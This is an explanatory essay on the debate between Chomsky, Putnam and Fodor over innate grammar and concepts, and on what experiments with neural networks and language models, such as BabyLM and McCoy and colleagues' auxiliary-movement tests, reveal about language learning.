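Fodor made a much broader claim than Chomsky. Suppose a psychologist shows a woman a series of coloured shapes and tells her which ones are "flurg". She first guesses that flurg things are green, but the next few shapes prove her wrong. She then guesses that they are green triangles, and every later shape fits. She has learned what "flurg" means, but only because she could already think about green things and triangles.

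Japola-DesVergnes (2013), in *No more Mad-dog Concept Nativism*, summarises what Fodor concluded from cases like this. If learning a concept means forming and testing hypotheses about what falls under it, people can learn only complex concepts, which they can put together from simpler ones. To test the hypothesis that flurg things are green, the woman must already have the concept of green, so she can't acquire it by testing that hypothesis. The simplest concepts must therefore be innate, or people must get them in some way other than learning.

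How surprising this is depends on how many concepts are simple. The philosopher John Locke hoped to build all concepts out of sensations. Fodor argued that this fails even for "buy", "automobile" and "typewriter". If nobody can define these in simpler terms, they count as simple too, so people don't learn them.

Putnam agreed with Fodor that no number of observations of the form "this A is a B" will produce the thought "all As are Bs" in a learner who has no way of thinking "all". Piattelli-Palmarini notes that Putnam had argued this in 1975. But Putnam and Fodor disagreed about what learning a concept involves. In his reply to Putnam, Fodor considered the idea that a learner acquires rules for using a word rather than its meaning. He answered that, by the same argument, people could not learn the rules of use either.

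Fodor's answer works if people learn rules by forming hypotheses about them. But a child learning to ride has no hypothesis about which way to steer when the bicycle tips. Practice changes what she does until she stays upright. If learning to use a word is partly like this, a learner could come to use "green" as her neighbours do without first having the concept in some inner language. According to Piattelli-Palmarini, Putnam also made a criticism very similar to one Papert had drawn from artificial intelligence at the meeting, that a machine can come to apply a concept absent from its original wiring.

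The linguist Norbert Hornstein, whose thesis committee Putnam headed, defended Fodor in a blog post, *Two shortish perusables* (2015). Hornstein argued that every theory of learning from evidence presupposes a space of possible hypotheses. Anyone who rejects Fodor's conclusion must show that learning is possible without such a space, or describe a different kind of learning, and Hornstein thought Putnam had done neither.

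A learner can have a space of possibilities without already having everything in it. Someone who knows the alphabet has the means to write any possible novel, but she doesn't already have all those novels. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (2025) uses ideas from computer science to make a similar objection more precise. It disputes what Fodor's side assumes about how much a set of concepts can express, how concepts are structured and what it takes to possess one, and it concludes that people do learn new concepts in an important sense. A few basic operations can carry out any computation a computer can perform, so a mind might start with very little and still build a great deal. Fodor's opposition to concept learning had grown stronger by 2008, when he wrote that the "very idea of concept learning" was confused.

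Even if Fodor was right, his argument gives Chomsky only limited support. It would restrict what general learning strategies can do, but it applies to "typewriter" as much as to "noun phrase", so it gives no reason to think that any of the innate concepts are used only for language.

Putnam never changed his mind about innate grammar. In a blog post, Putnam (2015) wrote that he and Chomsky had been debating the issue since his first paper on it. His decisive objection was now that universal grammar would have to provide for "all possible meanings". Chomsky had compared the language faculty to a box of switches and written that, once experience has set them, the child knows what particular expressions mean. Putnam asked how evolution could have equipped early humans with the meanings of "macroeconomic" and "quantum potential". Hornstein replied that Chomsky's claims are mostly about sentence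 structure, and that Chomsky regards how people acquire word meanings as a mystery. The objection is a bigger problem for Fodor, though Hornstein thought it also missed Fodor's point. Fodor had argued that people do not get these concepts by induction, and he could allow that they get them in some other way that nobody yet understands.

### The minimalist programme

From the 1990s Chomsky tried to reduce the part of grammar that is specific to language. In his minimalist programme, linguists take principles they had attributed to universal grammar and try to derive them from something more general. In Chomsky's version the central operation is Merge, which combines two items into a unit that can combine with others. Merge groups words without ordering them, and they get an order only when a person has to pronounce the sentence. A rule that works on what Merge builds therefore cannot refer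 to the leftmost "is", so structure dependence follows without a separate principle. Chomsky hoped to explain much of the rest by general requirements of efficient computation.

This sounds a little like Putnam in 1967, who had said that phrase-structure rules were the simplest procedures for almost any computer. In another blog post, *Pullum on Putnam* (2016), Hornstein allowed that one might see minimalism as Chomsky's way of substantiating that conjecture, but doubted that Putnam would have seen it that way. Hornstein is a minimalist who wants to replace as much of universal grammar as possible with general cognitive mechanisms. He complains that Putnam and later critics announce this result without deriving any of the detailed principles linguists have found.

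Chomsky moved towards Putnam on how much is specific to language, but moved less on learning. Putnam's general strategies are ways of finding things out from experience, which efficient computation is not. If efficient computation explains why grammar has a certain feature, the child still doesn't learn that feature from what she hears.

Chomsky also continued to treat language as a distinct biological endowment. Berwick and Chomsky (2010) describe it as a recent property of the human species that hardly varies from person to person, apart from serious pathology. They write that a baby from an Amazonian tribe who grew up in Boston would be indistinguishable from other Boston children "in linguistic and other cognitive functions". Putnam could have accepted this example, since he too thought that all humans share the same innate learning strategies. To tell the two views apart, one would need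 to know whether people also use Merge when they count, plan or make tools. If they do, even the core of Chomsky's later theory is general in Putnam's sense.

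## What machine learning shows about general learners

At Royaumont, Chomsky asked believers in general learning to describe a mechanism precisely enough to test. Seymour Papert described one there, the perceptron, a simple learning machine that Frank Rosenblatt had invented. But Papert (1980), in *Artificial Intelligence and General Development Mechanisms*, used it to ask what it would mean to call any of the machine's abilities innate.

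A perceptron receives a picture on a grid. Each of its many detectors tests only one small patch and gives a yes-or-no result. The machine multiplies each result by a weight, adds the products and outputs "yes" if the total passes a threshold. When a trainer marks an output wrong, the machine adjusts the weights.

Such a machine can learn whether a picture contains fewer than three separate blobs, even though no detector covers a whole blob. A theorem of Euler's implies that the number of blobs, if none has holes, is the number of black squares, minus the number of pairs that share a side, plus the number of solid two-by-two blocks. A row of three squares gives 3 − 2 = 1 and a two-by-two block gives 4 − 4 + 1 = 1, so a picture with both gives 2. Local detectors can check for squares, pairs and blocks, so the machine only has to find the weights 1, −1 and 1.

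Inspecting the untrained perceptron would reveal nothing about numbers of blobs, but its design makes that number learnable. Papert concluded that the number is innate in some senses and not in others. Chomsky replied that perceptrons had nothing to do with structure-dependent rules. But Papert's puzzle also arises for today's language models. Their designers put no grammar in, yet the design could still favour it in ways nobody has noticed.

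In his 1988 essay *Much Ado About Not Very Much*, Putnam was inclined to think that artificial intelligence had taught nothing important about the mind. One difficulty he stressed was getting a machine to generalise sensibly from experience. As far as he knew, no one who had ever entered Emerson Hall at Harvard could speak Inuit. A naive learner might infer that an Inuit speaker who walked in would lose the language. Even a child knows that this is wrong, but Putnam doubted that the child had learned it by comparing cases. Perhaps people have an innate tendency to believe that nobody suddenly loses a language.

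Putnam asked why children learning a language should not rely partly on "special-purpose heuristics" and partly on general strategies, both developed by evolution. This left room for some innate grammar, which he had seen no need for in 1967. He also allowed that one topic-neutral strategy might be enough for language and everything else, but he thought nobody had "any interesting ideas" about how it would work.

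### What a successful model would prove

Neural networks have become far better learners since then. In *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*, Warstadt and Bowman (2022) worked out when a network's success would count against innate grammar. If a network with no bias specific to language learns to move the main auxiliary from no more data than a child gets, then innate grammar isn't necessary for learning that rule. Children might still be born with the knowledge, because it would give them a head start over children who had to acquire it.

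A network's failure is harder to interpret than its success, because the network may lack something other than grammar that children have, such as eyesight, the melody of speech or people to talk to. Success without these advantages is strong evidence that language learning doesn't need innate grammar. Experiments of this kind can therefore support Putnam more easily than they can support Chomsky.

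The network may have biases, as every learner must, so long as they give it no more help than a child gets from hers. Warstadt and Bowman define a learner's innate advantage as the probability that it will end up with an acceptable grammar in a typical environment:

A(L, H*) = Σ P(e), summed over every environment e in which learner L arrives at one of the acceptable grammars H*.

If four kinds of upbringing are equally likely and the learner gets the grammar right in three of them, its advantage is 0.75. Nobody can measure this advantage for a human infant, so researchers still have to judge whether a network starts with more help than a child does.

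### How much text the models need

Large language models do not meet the condition on data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and (Large) Language Models* cites an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 10 to 35 million by age five. A large model may train on 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) or more. If each token counts as a word, 10 trillion is about 290,000 to a million times the number of words a child hears by age five.

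Since 2023, researchers have competed in the BabyLM Challenge to train good language models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. The usual test is BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs such as "The cats purr" and "The cats purrs". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 percent. Individual people score roughly 90 percent.

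Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) compared the results in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*. The best model, GPT-BERT, scored 81 percent after training on 10 million words and 86 percent after 100 million. That is impressive for a learner with no built-in grammar, though its training was not much like a child's experience. Only about 19 percent of GPT-BERT's training text was transcribed speech. Models in these studies also go through their text several times, often ten, whereas a child hears most sentences once.

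GPT-BERT won the BabyLM Challenge in 2024, and the next round hardly improved on it. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner on language tasks in the 100-million-word track averaged 58.4, while the best version of GPT-BERT, retrained by the organisers as a baseline, averaged 63.0. In the 10-million-word track, the winner beat GPT-BERT by one point. Some of the small models matched a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on BLiMP, so much of what BLiMP tests does not require enormous amounts of text. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced that the 2026 round adds Dutch and Chinese.

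### Which rule a network prefers

BLiMP mostly covers grammar that any large sample of English illustrates. The poverty of the stimulus argument concerns what a learner does when the evidence fits more than one rule. In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (2020), McCoy, Frank and Linzen tested this with small networks and a vocabulary of 75 words.

Each network was instructed either to repeat a statement or to turn it into a question. In training, it turned statements like "the newts do see my yak" into questions, but only repeated statements like "the newts who don't fly do see my yak". The training examples therefore fitted both the rule of moving the main auxiliary to the front and the rule of moving the first auxiliary. McCoy and colleagues then asked for a question from the second kind of statement. A network that moves the main auxiliary begins with "do", and one that moves the first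 auxiliary begins with "don't".

A network might choose "do" for some reason peculiar to this task, so they added a second task, in which the networks had to put past-tense sentences into the present. The training examples again fitted two rules, since the verb could agree with either its subject or the nearest noun. In "My zebra by the yaks swam", the verb should become "swims", to agree with "zebra", but a network that matches the verb to the nearest noun will produce "swim".

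The table gives the typical result over 100 runs for some of the designs. LSTMs and GRUs read a sentence word by word and update a memory as they go. Attention lets a network look back at earlier words. A tree network combines words into phrases, and phrases into larger phrases, using a grouping the experimenters supply.

| Network | Moved the main auxiliary | Made the verb agree with its subject |
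|---|---|---|
| LSTM without attention | 2% | 4% |
| GRU with one kind of attention | 78% | 0% |
| GRU with brackets around the phrases in its input | 35% | 0% |
| ON-LSTM, a design meant to find phrases itself | 5% | 5% |
| Tree network with the wrong phrases | 5% | 7% |
| Tree network with the correct phrases | 99% | 94% |

Two of the word-by-word designs usually moved the main auxiliary, but in the tense task every such design made the verb agree with the nearest noun. Their success with questions therefore did not come from a general tendency to use phrase structure. It was also inconsistent, with one design scoring anywhere from 17 to 90 percent depending on its random starting weights and the order of its examples.

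The word-by-word networks could learn the main-auxiliary rule. When McCoy and colleagues added examples that fitted only that rule, a GRU picked the correct first word every time. Without such examples, it almost always chose the other rule.

These results support Legate and Yang's point that a learner needs the right bias, and show that an ordinary network may not have it. They do not show that the bias must be specific to language. The experimenters gave the successful tree network the correct phrases, and McCoy and colleagues allow that a child might work these out from the melody of speech or from meaning, the source Putnam had proposed in 1980.

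A network with 75 words and one or two tasks has much less to learn from than a child. Yang and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early version of the kind of network used in current language models, on 10 to 50 million words, three quarters of them from speech. Bazin and colleagues report that with 10 million words, GPT-2 scored 65 percent on a set of constructions that linguists cite in poverty of the stimulus arguments. On questions it was hardly better than chance, and more text did not help.

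About 0.2 percent of the training data was direct evidence for the correct rule for forming questions, compared with the 0.03 percent that Legate and Yang counted in Nina's sentences. These networks therefore seem to need many more examples than a child does. Bazin and colleagues conclude that the models have not refuted the poverty of the stimulus argument and that the models' failures do not establish universal grammar.

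Defenders of general learning could argue that the networks fail because they are trained only on text, and some evidence from word learning supports this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2024 experiment in which Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on video from a camera worn by a child and on the speech around the child. The network learned to match words to pictures of objects about as well as a system trained on much more data, though it struggled with things like toys, which vary a lot in appearance.

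For grammar, the defence has had less success. In the 2025 BabyLM round, the only entry in the track for pictures and text scored below the two baseline models, though a separate paper from the same workshop, by Ganescu and colleagues, described models that beat the baselines. In another track, a larger model could give feedback on the learner's output, but Charpentier and colleagues report that these learners generally scored lower than models trained only on 100 million words of text. Researchers may not have found the right way to use pictures and conversation. Papert thought children discovered grammar by experimenting with language, and a model that mostly receives corrections does little experimenting.

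### Languages that people cannot learn

Chomsky said that people would not naturally pick up certain languages, such as one that forms questions by reversing the words of a statement. Andrea Moro and colleagues argued in 2023 that language models can learn both these "impossible" languages and possible ones, which would make the models poor guides to how humans learn.

Julie Kallini and colleagues challenged this in 2024. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, they tested models on rules that no known human language has, such as reversing the whole string or moving every even-numbered item to the front. The models learned languages with familiar kinds of rules more easily.

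This result makes it harder to use language models as evidence against Chomsky. If the models have no bias towards human languages, their success is good evidence that such a bias isn't necessary, but they are unlike people. Models that share people's limits are better models of people, but they may contain the bias that Chomsky said was innate. His critics would then need to show that the models' preference comes from something more general, such as how easily a pattern can be compressed.

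This is plausible for some of the invented languages. Moving the even-numbered words to the front separates words that help to predict each other, so any learner that relies on nearby words will struggle. Reversal keeps neighbours together, so it needs another explanation. A language with the first-auxiliary rule would be a harder test, because it would differ from English in only a few sentences. Children avoid that rule, but most of McCoy and colleagues' networks followed it, and GPT-2 barely distinguished grammatical questions from ungrammatical ones.

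### One learner for many tasks

Putnam spoke of multipurpose learning strategies, and by late 2026 general-purpose models could prove theorems and control robots as well as write. In 1988 he had guessed that theorem proving might be within reach because it is a relatively closed field. On his view, it is more surprising that the models can control robots.

This range matters because of Papert's puzzle about hidden innateness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that engineers designed transformers, the networks behind current language models, to process language. Their attention mechanism finds links between distant words, which could amount to a preference for grammatical structure. Warstadt and Bowman think such networks start with little bias towards grammar, partly because these networks work so well in other fields. The more fields one design can learn, the less likely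 its success with language is to depend on something useful only for language.

The range of tasks that general-purpose models can do doesn't show that a general learner could learn a language from the evidence a child gets. These models first learn from vast amounts of human-written text, and their skill at other tasks may depend on it.

Language models go some way towards meeting Putnam's demand for an account of general strategies. During training, a model predicts the next word in a text and adjusts its weights to reduce the error. This procedure doesn't refer to any particular topic, and it is explicit enough to meet Chomsky's challenge at Royaumont.

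But human text contains much of the background knowledge that worried Putnam. People who write about travellers take for granted that nobody forgets a language by entering a building. A model can learn this from their writing, even if the writers knew it innately. Putnam had described a machine that would acquire background knowledge from people, as a child does, so training a model on human text is close to a project he thought worth attempting. Such a model still doesn't explain how a child learns so much from so little text. And because researchers understand only parts of what happens inside a model, they can know how it learns without knowing what strategies it has learned.

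### Whether good sentences show knowledge of grammar

In *Modern language models refute Chomsky’s approach to language*, Piantadosi (2024) argues that the success of large models undermines strong claims about innateness. Networks trained only to predict text can write whole stories with embedded clauses and correct agreement. Their internal states also resemble the tree diagrams that linguists draw. The networks developed this tree-like structure because it helped with prediction, without anyone building it in.

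Piantadosi compares training a network to the work of a physicist who is unsure whether gravity weakens with distance or with distance squared. The physicist can write F = α/r + (1 − α)/r² and find the value of α that best fits the measurements. A value near 0 favours the distance-squared theory. Choosing α therefore chooses between the theories, and Piantadosi thinks training a network chooses among theories of language in the same way. The resulting theory does not separate grammar from meaning, which Putnam would have liked.

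The comparison shows how a general method can find structure in language, and it counts against the claim that no amount of text would be enough for this. But the physicist fits a theory of gravity to measurements of gravity itself. A network is fitted to text, whereas Putnam and Chomsky disagreed about children, who learn from much less language.

In 2023, Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull responded to the enthusiasm about language models. According to *On the Compatibility of Generative AI and Generative Linguistics* (Portelance and Jasbi, 2024), one of their arguments was that the models cannot tell an ungrammatical sentence from an unlikely one. Chomsky had made the same objection in the 1950s to programs that counted short sequences of words. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and the same words in reverse order are not, though nobody was likely to say either.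 Portelance and Jasbi answer that a network's weights may contain knowledge of grammar that the probabilities it assigns to sentences don't reveal. They consider language models useful to Chomsky's programme because researchers can build different innate assumptions into the models and compare what the models learn.

They also explain why producing the right words is not enough. "Pancakes or bacon and eggs" can mean a choice between pancakes and a plate of bacon and eggs, or it can mean eggs with a choice of pancakes or bacon. English speakers know both groupings, but a machine that strings words together could produce the phrase without representing either.

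Dupre develops this objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The poverty of the stimulus argument is about what people know, so a model counts against it only if it acquires the same knowledge. What people write depends on their beliefs and intentions as well as their grammar, so the most compact summary of their writing need not contain a separate grammar. Linguists also choose between grammars by looking at other languages and at how children develop, and this evidence plays no role in training a model. Critics of Piantadosi's argument include Veno Volenec and Charles Reiss, who replied to it in 2025.

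Dupre's reasoning justifies doubt about what models have learned, but it doesn't show that any particular model lacks a human-like grammar. Researchers can investigate that directly by training a second network to predict some grammatical fact, such as whether the subject is singular, from the model's internal activity. Then they alter that activity and see whether the verb changes to match. If it does, the model was using the information. Nobody can run this experiment on a child, so even a complete account of a model's grammar would have to be compared with linguists' theories of what children know, which have changed several times since 1967.
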